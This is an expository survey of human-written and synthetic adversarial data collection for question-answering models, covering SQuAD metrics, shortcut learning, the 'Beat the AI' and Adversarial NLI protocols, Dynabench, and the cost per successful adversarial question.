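# Human-written and synthetic adversarial data for training robust question-answering and language models

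## Question answering, adversarial examples and the question of replacement

In research on question answering, an adversarial example is a valid example that a person can answer but a given model gets wrong. Researchers collect these examples to find where a model fails and to train a better one. In dynamic adversarial data collection, people write examples while a live model tries to answer them. The researchers then retrain the model on the questions it got wrong and repeat the process with the new model. This is slow and expensive, so researchers have also trained generators to write adversarial examples. How far this synthetic data can replace human-written adversarial data is still an open question, and much of the evidence comes from one task, extractive question answering.

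### Answering by selecting a span

In extractive question answering, a model receives a passage and a question and returns a span, an unbroken run of words from the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a passage describing precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is the one-word span "gravity". To answer by understanding the passage, a reader has to see that "under" introduces a cause here, not a place.

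The model answers by picking the start and end of a span in the passage, rather than writing its own text. This is not trivial, because a typical passage in this dataset has about 150 tokens (words and punctuation marks), which makes over 11,000 possible spans.

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote the questions. Each worker saw a paragraph, had about four minutes to write up to five questions on it, and highlighted the answers. This is standard data collection because no model was used.

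### Exact match and F1

Two scores measure how good a predicted span is. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the prediction equals the reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit. It treats both answers as unordered bags of tokens and combines precision *P*, the share of predicted tokens that appear in the reference, with recall *R*, the share of reference tokens that appear in the prediction:

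$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference is "New York" and the model returns "New York City". Two of the three predicted tokens are in the reference, so *P* = 2/3. Both reference tokens are in the prediction, so *R* = 1. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{2}{3} \cdot 1}{\frac{2}{3} + 1} = 0.8$$

while EM is 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which still lists these as the two standard metrics for the task, uses an equivalent shortcut: twice the number of shared tokens over the total number of tokens in both answers, here 4/5.

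Test questions often have several reference answers from different people. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, spell out the usual rule: take the best match among the references for each question, then average over the questions. For a test set of *N* questions this gives

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{r \in R_j} F_1(r, m_j)$$

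where *m<sub>j</sub>* is the model's answer to question *j* and *R<sub>j</sub>* is the set of reference answers to it. Researchers usually quote the result out of 100.

The gap between EM and F1 matters when deciding whether a model was really wrong. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) use the New York case to explain why they counted any answer with an F1 above 40 as a success for the model. People do not score 100 either. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against the others' on the SQuAD test set, they got 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1. Most mismatches were about where to cut the span ("monsoon trough" or "movement of the monsoon trough") rather than the answer itself.

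EM and F1 work much less well for models that write answers in their own words. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had people judge 1,288 answers from eight language models. EM correlated with those judgements at 0.22 and F1 at 0.40, compared with 0.85 for the best of three language models acting as judge. A model that answers "93.5%" where the reference is "93.5" gets an EM of 0. So a low EM or F1 from a chat model is weak evidence that it misread the passage. The problem is probably smaller for models that can only select spans, though the study did not test any.

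### Why a high score can mean little

A shortcut is a cue that leads to the right answer on many examples in a dataset without the understanding the question was meant to require. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) examines three shortcuts in extractive question answering: looking for the answer in the first sentence, looking for it in the sentence that shares the most words with the question, and picking the only phrase of the right type, such as the only date.

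Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, discuss the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage names two palaces and the church as examples of building activity, each followed by dates in brackets. A reader can answer by finding a date next to the words "St. Kazimierz Church", although the question appears to require connecting several sentences. They designed a simple model, FastQA, around this kind of matching, and it scored 77.1 F1 on the SQuAD test set, close to the 77.3 of a more elaborate model of the time. When they checked its output by hand, the matching rule accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and about 35 of 55 mistakes.

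Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, found that for 76.3% of SQuAD development questions, the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. BiDAF, the model they tested, scored 80.6 F1 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest. When it saw only the first two words of each question, it still got at least half credit on 22.4% of them. On the 15.7% of questions that their simple rules marked as hard, its F1 was 45.2, compared with 77.2 on the whole set.

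To prevent this, SQuAD's workers were told to use their own words, and the interface blocked copying and pasting. But workers with the paragraph on screen and under a minute per question tend to rephrase a sentence only lightly, and in standard data collection they get no feedback when a question is too easy.

Training on questions that contain shortcuts can make a model worse at questions that don't. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) edited SQuAD examples into pairs, where one version had a shortcut and the other could only be solved by recognising a paraphrase. They then varied the share of shortcut versions in the training data. In one of their two datasets, BiDAF's score on the paraphrase questions fell from 69 F1 when there were no shortcut versions to 55 when they made up 90% of the data. Shortcut questions were also quicker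 to learn. BERT, a stronger model, reached 90 F1 on its training data after 250 steps with the shortcut versions and 350 with the others. They argue that the model fits the shortcut early, and that this hinders it from learning anything more demanding later.

A held-out test set collected by the same process as the training data does not expose the problem, because the same shortcuts work on it. Miller and colleagues collected new test questions with almost the same procedure as SQuAD and ran over 100 existing models on them. Scores barely changed on new Wikipedia passages, so the models had not simply overfitted to the old test set. On Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, average F1 fell by 14.0 and 17.4 points respectively, while human scores fell by about 3. The SQuAD score therefore overstated how general the models' skill was, though the experiment doesn't show that shortcuts caused the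 drop.

Testing on a different dataset is the usual remedy, but it is unreliable. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked popular question-answering models by how little they depended on five known shortcuts, then checked which test sets reproduced that ranking. The ranking from NaturalQuestions, a widely used outside dataset, had a rank correlation of 0.09 with theirs, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while the ranking from SQuAD's own validation set had a correlation of 0.70. They also note that SQuAD is still the default training set for most popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

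Word overlap is also a problem for newer systems. According to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), even models trained specifically to represent the meaning of a text struggle when two texts share most of their words but differ in an attribute or a relation.

### Asking people to fool the model

If the questions are too easy, researchers can search for hard ones. Adversarial examples are familiar from image recognition, where an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to see and the model changes its answer. This method is harder to apply to text because changing a single word can change what a sentence means.

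Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided this problem by leaving the original text unchanged and adding a distracting sentence at the end of the passage. Their method starts with a question, such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" A program swaps key words for related ones (ABC becomes NBC, domestic becomes foreign), picks a fake answer of a matching type ("Central Park") and turns the result into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers fix the grammar and remove any sentence that contradicts the true answer. The program then tests the remaining sentences on the model and keeps the one that harms its performance most.

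Average F1 across sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In a milder version of the test, which used one approved sentence chosen at random, BiDAF's F1 fell by about 30 points and people's by 3.4. Jia and Liang describe this weakness as the reverse of the one in image models, which react to changes that don't matter. Question-answering models miss changes that do matter, because they treat a sentence with the right words as if it contained the answer.

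Attacks of this kind, like those that alter single characters, modify an existing example by a fixed procedure. They are easy to run and useful for demonstrating one weakness at a time. They also produce odd text, such as a mention of the NBC division of Central Park in an article on American television, and a model can learn to resist one procedure without improving at reading comprehension.

To create a human adversarial question, a person leaves the passage unchanged and writes a new question that the model in the loop answers incorrectly. The question can use any wording and require any kind of reasoning. Bartolo and colleagues collected 36,000 of these questions, now known as AdversarialQA, writing a third of them against each of three models. The longest run of words shared by question and passage averages 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the part written against the strongest model, so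 the writers did move away from questions that a model can answer through word overlap.

A question also has to be fair, since anyone can defeat a model with nonsense. In *Dynabench*, a platform for collecting such data, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ask for examples that the target model gets wrong but another person does not. These questions are natural in that a person wrote them in full, but they are not necessarily what a curious reader would ask, because the writer was trying to beat a model.

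### The models involved

Five models come up repeatedly in this research:

- BiDAF (2016) reads the passage and the question with recurrent networks, which process text word by word, and matches each against the other.
- BERT (2018) is a transformer, the network design that current language models also use. It first learns about language in general by guessing hidden words in a large body of text, and then trains on questions.
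- RoBERTa (2019) has the same design as BERT, with a longer first stage of training on more text.
- ELECTRA (2020) spends that first stage learning to spot words that a smaller network has swapped in.
- BART (2020) learns by restoring damaged text, so it can also write. Its job here is to generate questions, and the other four answer them.

The versions of BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa that Bartolo and colleagues' writers tried to fool scored 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 F1 on SQuAD. All five models are far weaker than current language models, and each question-answering model here does one narrow job. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that answering questions with a single span from one passage does not represent question answering more broadly. Results from these models can show whether a way of making training data works in a setting where researchers can measure it well, but separate evidence is needed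 to show whether it also works for today's models.

### What it would mean to replace human data

"Can synthetic data replace human data?" can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

One question is whether developers could train a model without human adversarial examples. They can test this by training two copies of the same model, one on machine-written questions and one on human-written ones, and comparing how well each handles hard questions. However, the generator that writes the machine questions also has to learn from some source what a hard question looks like. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) was the first work to use synthetic adversarial data against human attackers in question answering. Its best generator learned partly from AdversarialQA, a dataset of human-written adversarial questions. A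 model trained only on that generator's output therefore still depends on human adversarial questions, even though its own training data contains none.

A more modest hope is that synthetic data can make a small set of human-written questions more useful. The developer keeps the human questions, trains a generator on them and adds the generator's much larger output to the training data. The right comparison is between human data alone and human plus synthetic data. If the combination works better, people are still necessary, but each question they write contributes more to training. This could easily be true even if synthetic data alone were a poor substitute for human data.

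The remaining question is whether a generator can also test if the finished model is harder to fool. A generator trained on old attacks will tend to produce similar ones. If the model was trained on that generator's output, a good score might only mean that it has adapted to the generator. New human attackers can watch how the finished model responds and try something else, which is why *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* also reports an experiment in which crowdworkers wrote new questions to try to fool the finished models.

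## How people write examples against a live model

To build AdversarialQA, Bartolo and colleagues kept most of SQuAD's procedure and added a model that answered each question as soon as its writer submitted it. They recruited crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for the task, which they called "Beat the AI", and gave them the same Wikipedia passages that SQuAD uses.

### The "Beat the AI" protocol

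A single question goes through these steps:

1. The annotator reads a passage.
2. The annotator writes a question about it and highlights the answer in the passage.
3. The model receives the passage and the question, but not the highlighted answer, and returns a span of its own.
4. The program computes the F1 between the two spans. If it is above 40%, the model wins and the annotator has to try again.
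5. If it is 40% or lower, the annotator wins, and the program saves the passage, the question and the annotator's answer.

Each task asked for up to five winning questions. The instructions warned against reusing words from the passage and required that each question have only one correct answer in it. The second rule matters because the program only compares the model's span with the annotator's. If a passage contains two correct answers and the model picks the one the annotator didn't highlight, the program records a win even though the model made no mistake.

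The three models in the loop, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, were trained only on SQuAD. For each model, the dataset has 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

Some earlier datasets also used a model to remove easy questions, but only after people had finished writing. With a live model, annotators see immediately when a question fails to fool it, and can form a theory about the model's weaknesses and test it on the next question.

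### Screening the writers and checking their questions

Only workers in Canada, the UK or the US could take part, and they needed an approval rate above 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks on the site. In a training exercise, they then wrote questions for two given answers, marked the answers to two given questions, wrote one full question-answer pair, and finally tried to beat BiDAF. The researchers reviewed each person's output by hand and accepted 752 of 1,386 workers.

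Accepted workers remained under review. After every batch, the researchers read a sample of each worker's tasks. For a worker who had completed *n* tasks, the sample size was

$$k = \lfloor 5 \log_{10}(n) + 1 \rfloor$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. This gives one task after the first, 6 after ten and 11 after a hundred, so new workers got close attention and the researchers' reading load grew slowly. If a worker's success rate fell below 80% at any point, the researchers removed the worker and deleted everything that person had written. This happened to 99 people.

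Finally, the researchers checked whether the questions could be answered. At least three other workers saw each validation and test question without the original answer and highlighted their own. A question counted as answerable if at least one of their answers matched the original. By this measure, 87.95% of the questions written against BiDAF were answerable, compared with 85.41% for BERT and 82.63% for RoBERTa. The researchers dropped the questions that failed, along with all the work of any question writer who had fewer than half of their questions pass.

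It is hard to know how much of the decline comes from bad questions and how much from difficult ones. Three non-experts can all miss a fair question, and Bartolo and colleagues accept that the rule discards some valid questions. They didn't run this check on the training questions, so those probably include some that nobody could answer from the passage.

### Retraining between rounds

AdversarialQA used a stronger model for each successive part, but none of these models was trained on the questions that the previous one had answered incorrectly. Collection becomes dynamic when researchers add this training step, as Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did over three rounds in *Adversarial NLI*.

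The task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a passage. The writer receives a passage and one of these three labels, and must write a statement that fits the label but that the model misclassifies. After each attempt, the writer sees the probability the model gave to each label. If the model was right, the writer can try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. After fooling the model, the writer explains why it might have been fooled.

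One passage described *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror remake of a 1978 film of the same name. In 2019, the writer wrote, "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." This was correct at the time, but the model classified it as definitely incorrect.

Two other people then labelled each statement that had fooled the model, and a third broke ties. If the verifiers agreed on a different label, their label replaced the writer's. If there was no majority, the researchers discarded the example.

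| Round | Model in the loop | Trained on | Passages | Attempts that fooled the model | Fooled it and passed verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One BERT model | Two standard inference datasets | Wikipedia | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | The same, a fact-checking dataset and round 1 | Wikipedia | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models | All of the above and round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides | 17.5% | 8.6% |

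The last two columns show the risk of using unverified data. In the first round, nearly two fifths of the apparent wins failed verification, and in the later rounds about half did. As a model improves, it makes real errors less often, so human mistakes and debatable labels can make up a larger share of the apparent wins.

In the second and third rounds, the program picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each attempt, to stop writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model. The models differed only in the random seed used in training. Bartolo and colleagues also retrained RoBERTa on the same SQuAD data with new random seeds and tested it on the questions that had beaten the original. The original had got none of the test questions exactly right, while the retrained models averaged 16%, which is evidence that quirks specific to one training run are common.

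In theory, retraining also forces writers to find new weaknesses. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, give the example of a first model that is bad with numbers. Writers will use many numbers to fool it. The next model trains on those examples, so number tricks should stop working and appear less often in the next round's data. To look for this pattern, an expert linguist labelled all 3,200 development examples by the kind of reasoning they required. The share that required numerical reasoning was 40.8% in round 1, 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3.

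The drop fits the predicted pattern except in its timing. The share hardly moved between rounds 1 and 2, when the model had just been retrained and the passages still came from the same source. It halved in round 3, when the researchers brought in new kinds of text. Nie and colleagues counted numbers in 73% of round 2 passages and only 42% of round 3 passages, which could explain much of the drop. Basic inferences, such as negation, comparison, and cause and effect, are better evidence of a shift. Their share rose from 31.4% to 41.2% between the first two rounds, although the change from BERT to RoBERTa may have contributed as much as the retraining.

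### Dynabench

Running such a loop takes a fast model server, a writing interface and enough verifiers, and at first each project built its own. In 2020, Facebook AI released Dynabench, a shared platform that runs in a web browser (*Dynaboard*, Facebook AI, 2021). As Kiela and colleagues describe it, a task owner supplies a model, a set of passages and a pool of annotators. Writers see the model's prediction and can inspect which words contributed most to it.

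The platform's measure of a model is the validated model error rate, or vMER:

$$\text{vMER} = \frac{\text{model errors that people confirmed as valid}}{\text{all examples written against the model}}$$

A lower rate means the model is harder to fool. The rate also depends on the interface and on who is attacking, so Kiela and colleagues caution against comparing it across tasks.

Dynabench started with four tasks. The question-answering task used AdversarialQA as its first round. In the second round, the model in the loop was a RoBERTa trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA, which made collection for this task dynamic. The inference task added a fourth round to Adversarial NLI, using two models of different designs.

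The other two tasks used different methods to get good examples from people. For sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral), some writers edited a sentence from a real review until it fooled the model, and others wrote from scratch. The edited sentences were more varied linguistically. For hate speech, the organisers trained and supported a small team of analysts instead of using crowdworkers. For about half of the entries from the second round on, the analysts also made a minimal change that flipped the correct label, so that the model couldn't rely on surface features that both versions shared.

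Repeated rounds can also fail to improve the model overall, because writers may concentrate on one weakness, and a model retrained to fix it may forget something it handled well before. Kiela and colleagues therefore recommend testing each new model on the data from all earlier rounds.

Facebook no longer runs Dynabench. Kiela and colleagues' code repository now directs contributors to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for its hardware benchmarks. When MLCommons announced its Dynabench working group, the platform had over 1,800 registered users and more than 500,000 examples. A broader group is now responsible for it, and MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page lists Max Bartolo, first author on *Beat the AI*, as a co-lead. The group plans new tasks and better support for experiments with large language models, but it is still looking for sustainable funding. It gives no figures for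 current use, so it is unclear how much new data people are writing on the platform.

Dynabench's design is still influential. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a study of how to build tests for robots and simulated agents, calls Dynabench "the clearest precedent" for benchmarks that turn a system's failures into new test cases, but notes that scores from different versions of such a benchmark may not be comparable.

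### Paying for wins or paying for every attempt

Bartolo and colleagues accepted only questions that fooled the model. Nie and colleagues also kept failed attempts, and paid a bonus for each attempt that fooled the model and passed verification.

Under the win-only rule, the dataset contains only questions that one particular model got wrong. This concentrates the data on that model's failures but leaves out everything the model could already do. Bartolo and colleagues point out that SQuAD can be seen as an extreme case of the same procedure, in which the model would always be wrong and every question would be accepted. As the model improves, the rule excludes more questions, and the remaining ones differ more from ordinary questions.

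The rule also gives writers a reason to submit bad questions. Unless somebody catches it, an ambiguous question or one with a carelessly marked answer gets the same credit as one that really fools the model. In "Beat the AI", the main deterrent was the risk of losing access to the task after a manual review. Adversarial NLI addresses the problem more directly by paying writers a bonus only when other people agree with the label.

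Accepting every example produces a much larger and more mixed dataset. More than four in five of the statements that people wrote for Adversarial NLI did not fool the model, and these went into the training set without verification, which made the labels noisier. Their writers were still trying to make them hard, and including them keeps the training data from consisting only of examples that one model gets wrong. For the development and test sets, Nie and colleagues used only verified wins, so those sets are as selective as they would be under the win-only rule. They also reserved some writers for the test set, to check that models weren't just learning individual writing styles.

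It is still uncertain which incentive is better. The two projects used different tasks, passages and models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the payment rule. Kiela and colleagues also suggest rewarding people for examples on which the model is very unsure, even if it answers correctly.

### How the questions change as the model gets stronger

The three parts of AdversarialQA share the same instructions and source of passages, which makes it easier to see how the model in the loop affects the questions. Questions in the RoBERTa part overlap less with the wording of their passages than SQuAD questions do, and most of that drop came from having any model in the loop, even a weak one. In the part written against BiDAF, the longest run of words shared by question and passage already averages only 2.2 words.

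Bartolo and colleagues labelled 100 questions from each dataset by hand to see what answering them required. In SQuAD, the passage stated the answer almost word for word in 57% of cases. For questions written against BiDAF, this fell to 8%. Paraphrase was more common in all three adversarial datasets than in SQuAD, and the share of questions that needed outside knowledge or several steps of inference kept rising as the model got stronger.

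Their examples show how little a question has to change to become harder. One passage listed the cast of the film *Stormy Monday* as Tommy Lee Jones, Melanie Griffith, Sting and Sean Bean. The question was which musician was in the film, and a reader can answer it only by knowing who Sting is. Another passage said that Tamara de Lempicka married a lawyer named Tadeusz Łempicki and, separately, that she represented the Art Deco style. The question was "Into what family did the artist who represented the Art Deco style marry?" A reader has to work out who the artist is before looking for her marriage.

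Comparison questions, such as which of two people was elected earlier, don't follow the trend. They made up 11% of the sample written against BiDAF, 1% for BERT and 3% for RoBERTa. With samples of 100, the difference between BERT and RoBERTa is too small to be meaningful, but the drop from BiDAF is large, probably because BiDAF was especially bad at comparisons. DROP is a dataset with many such questions. On the DROP questions with single-span answers, BiDAF scored 8.6 F1 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, against 28.9 for BERT and 39.4 for RoBERTa. Writers seem to have found what each model was bad at, so stronger models did not get more of every kind of hard question.

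The answers also grew longer, from an average of 2.6 words in SQuAD to 3.2 in the RoBERTa part, and fewer of them were dates, names or numbers, which a model can pick out by type. People found the questions harder too. When the researchers scored one randomly chosen validator per test question, F1 was 78.5 for the BiDAF part, 76.9 for BERT and 73.7 for RoBERTa.

### What the work is like

*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, 2022) is a rare first-hand account by annotators. The three wrote 100 questions on Dynabench for a shared task at the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection. All had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. The model they tried to fool came from *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, and it stayed the same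 throughout.

The question writers found the model extremely difficult to fool. It handled synonyms well, as well as names and dates, even when the passage contained several distracting names. The writers did better with questions that required information from separate parts of the passage, or that asked both "what" and "why" and so needed a long answer. They noticed that the model tended to give short answers and began to exploit this. When they asked for the "full location" of a television show's plot, the model returned "South Pacific Ocean" and left out the mysterious island. Practice seems to have helped. In the sessions where one person worked alone, the success rate rose from zero in the first to 61% in the fourth, though these sessions covered only 49 questions.

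The annotators also found the work tiring, and they skipped passages that looked hopeless. When all three worked together, they disagreed about what would fool the model, felt unproductive, and sometimes submitted a question without finishing the discussion. Many of their successful questions were unnatural. One begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass" and continues for another 17 words. The annotators expect such datasets to contain more long, contrived questions as models improve, partly because the answer always has to be one continuous span. They suggest that platforms score questions for naturalness.

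Dynabench credited the experts with 47 wins, but they reported that two were invalid because they had highlighted the wrong answer. The model's answer didn't match the highlighted span, so the platform counted an error that the model hadn't made. The experts were judging their own work before anyone else had validated it, so they may have missed other invalid wins, such as questions with a second correct answer.

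The opposite mistake was more common. In ten cases the model was wrong but the platform marked its answer correct, usually because the answer passed the 40% F1 threshold. For example, one question was what the film producer Eric Fellner was working on. The correct answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", and the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", which is a different film. Every word of the model's answer appears in the correct one, so F1 is above 70%. If the threshold is low enough to accept "New York City" for "New York", this answer passes too. If the dataset had kept only questions scored as wins against the model, it would have lost a real example of the model misreading a passage.

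## What human adversarial examples cost and why the cost rises

AdversarialQA cost about $27,000, or $0.75 for each of its 36,000 questions. This total, from Bartolo and colleagues, includes screening the workers, writing the questions and validating them. Writers earned $2 per task of up to five winning questions, so writing the 36,000 questions cost at least $14,400. That leaves up to $12,600 for screening, validation and discarded work. The researchers also tried restricting the task to workers with Amazon's "Master" qualification. Quality was about the same, but output fell by nearly 90%.

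A larger project paid less per question, but most of its questions did not fool a model. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) report spending about $50,000 over seven months, including pilot studies, to collect over 150,000 questions at about $0.33 each. Workers were randomly assigned to three groups, and each group wrote about 50,000 questions. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool an ELECTRA model, and the third saw no model. Only about 13,600 questions in the BERT group and 17,500 in the ELECTRA group fooled the model. If these two groups accounted for two thirds of the spending, each successful question cost a little over $1.

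Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and validating a natural language inference example at about $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, two standard datasets. The people who built the datasets provided these figures privately. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, also estimate that an adversarial example costs about twice as much as an ordinary one, because people take longer to write and verify it. Their estimate is per example collected, whether or not it fooled the model.

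Wallace and colleagues collected 11,000 statements by each of three methods: with no model, against a fixed model, and against a model that they retrained after each of 20 rounds. Three other workers labelled each statement, and two more did so if the first three disagreed. Of the statements written without a model, 7,684 passed this check, compared with 6,911 of those written against the retrained model, so adversarial collection wasted somewhat more of the writers' work.

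### More failed attempts for each success

In "Beat the AI", writers fooled BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. At these rates, fooling a model five times takes an average of 8.4 attempts with BiDAF and 11.4 with RoBERTa. The average task lasted 552 seconds with BiDAF, 722 with BERT and 686 with RoBERTa. If writers fooled the model the full five times in most tasks, each attempt took about a minute with each model, and tasks with BERT and RoBERTa took longer mainly because more attempts failed.

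The pay per task stayed at $2, so the writers' average earnings fell from about $13 an hour against BiDAF to between $10 and $10.50 against the two stronger models.

In *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers tried to fool a much stronger model, an ELECTRA trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA and synthetic adversarial questions. Only 1.86% of their questions fooled it and passed validation. The median question took 61.5 seconds to write, but each validated success took 4,863 seconds (81 minutes). Another group wrote questions without a model in the loop, and 0.63% of those fooled the same ELECTRA. Trying to beat the model tripled the success rate and added only about four seconds per question. Each condition had 2,000 questions, so the 1.86% estimate rests on about 37 successes and is imprecise.

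| Source | Model in the loop | Payment | Who checked the questions | Share that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartolo and colleagues, *Beat the AI* | BiDAF; BERT; RoBERTa | $2 per task of up to five wins | The researchers, on samples of each worker's tasks | 59.4%; 47.1%; 44.0% |
| Kaushik and colleagues | BERT; ELECTRA | $0.75 per five questions, plus $0.15 per win | Other workers, on about a fifth of the questions | About 27%; about 35% |
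| *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* | RoBERTa trained on human questions; RoBERTa also trained on synthetic ones | $0.20 per question, plus $0.50 per validated win | An expert, on every win | 17.6%; 8.8% |
| Bartolo and colleagues, *Models in the Loop* | ELECTRA also trained on synthetic questions | Base pay, plus a bonus per validated win | Three other workers, on every question | 1.86% |

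These rates do not form a single trend, because the studies gave writers different incentives. In "Beat the AI", only questions that fooled the model counted, so writers had to keep trying. In the other three studies, writers could submit a question that the model answered correctly and still collect their base pay, so some probably settled for easy questions. The difference in incentives may matter a great deal, since writers fooled a BERT model 47.1% of the time under the first rule and about 27% under the second, although the passages and the model's training data also differed.

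Bartolo, Thrush and their co-authors suggest that their rate was so far below 8.8% partly because of stricter validation and partly because ELECTRA is more robust than RoBERTa.

Comparisons within a study are safer. Wallace and colleagues used the same passages for all three methods and ran them at the same time of day. The fooling rate stayed roughly constant for the fixed model and fell for the retrained one. The drop from 17.6% to 8.8% also comes from a single randomised trial with equal pay. Both results suggest that better training makes a model more expensive to attack. A higher score on ordinary questions is a less reliable sign that a model is hard to fool. Kaushik and colleagues' ELECTRA scored slightly higher than their BERT on such questions (81.2 F1 against 80.5), yet workers fooled it more often.

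The time per win also depends on the writers' skill. Three linguists, Romero Diaz and colleagues, also faced a model strengthened with synthetic data. A linguist working alone took 25 minutes and 37 seconds per win, about a third of the crowdworkers' 81 minutes. On these figures, an expert is cheaper if paid less than about three times a crowdworker's hourly rate. Working in pairs raised the combined time per win to 46 minutes, and in threes to 74. The comparison probably overstates the linguists' advantage, because they could skip difficult passages and judged their own wins.

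### The price of a successful question

Suppose a project pays *b* for every question and a bonus *s* for each one that fools the model, and that a fraction *r* of the questions succeed. Then *N* questions cost *bN* in base pay and *srN* in bonuses, and they yield *rN* successes. The cost per success is

$$C = \frac{bN + srN}{rN} = \frac{b}{r} + s$$

The crowdworkers in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* earned $0.20 per question and a $0.50 bonus. With the same pay, the cost at three of the fooling rates above would be:

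| Fooling rate | Base pay per success | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.6% | $1.14 | $0.50 | $1.64 |
| 8.8% | $2.27 | $0.50 | $2.77 |
| 1.86% | $10.75 | $0.50 | $11.25 |

When the fooling rate halves, the base pay spent per question that fools the model doubles, while the bonus per success stays the same. At a fooling rate of 1.86%, nearly all of the money is spent on questions that did not fool the model.

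The first two totals are slightly too low for budgeting because they use success rates averaged over annotators (17.6% and 8.8%). A budget depends on the share of all questions that succeed, which was 15.5% and 6.7% in that trial. Using those shares raises the totals to $1.79 and $3.49.

None of these totals includes platform fees or validation. If a project validates only the questions that appear to fool the model, and half of those are invalid, as in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, it has to validate two questions for every one it keeps. Validating every question is much more expensive, because with three validators per question and a fooling rate of 1.86%, each success takes about 160 individual checks.

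The formula also holds base pay fixed, although fair base pay depends on how long the work takes. Kaushik and colleagues set workers' pay to come to $15 an hour. At that wage, each success against the strengthened ELECTRA, which took 81 minutes, would cost about $20 before any bonus.

### What the extra questions are worth

Each additional question also tends to improve a model less than the ones before it. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* reports that RoBERTa's scores began to level off at around 5,000 to 6,000 human adversarial training questions. Going from 8,000 to 10,000 added only 0.5 F1 on the AdversarialQA test set. Those last 2,000 questions would cost $1,500 at AdversarialQA's average price, or $22,500 at $11.25 each.

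This curve describes one model and one dataset, so it doesn't show that further human data would be useless. AdversarialQA's question writers worked against three models that were never retrained on their questions, so many later questions may have exposed the same weaknesses as earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues retrained their model after every round, and the new examples kept improving its accuracy after the gains from ordinary examples had levelled off. They conclude that a few adversarial examples are better value than many ordinary ones, even at twice the price. Their results support this only for larger collections, because ordinary data produced the more accurate model in each of the first four rounds.

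Kiela and colleagues accept that dynamic collection is expensive and expect the cost to grow as models improve. But they argue that adversarial datasets may last longer as benchmarks, so the higher price "could turn out to be a bargain". For example, a test question that costs twice as much but stays difficult for twice as long costs the same per year of use. They describe this as a bet and give no figures for how long such datasets last. The argument is also mainly about test sets. A question can remain a useful test for years even if training on it would barely improve a model.

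### Paying experts to defeat current models

Writing a question that a recent language model fails can take specialist knowledge, which changes who does the work and how they are rewarded. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (September 2024) invited experts in all fields to contribute. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

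The best 50 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) earned $5,000 each, and the next 500 earned $500 each. Most of the nearly 1,000 contributors were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Every question needed a detailed solution and a short, checkable answer that a quick internet search would not find. One question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in hummingbirds supports.

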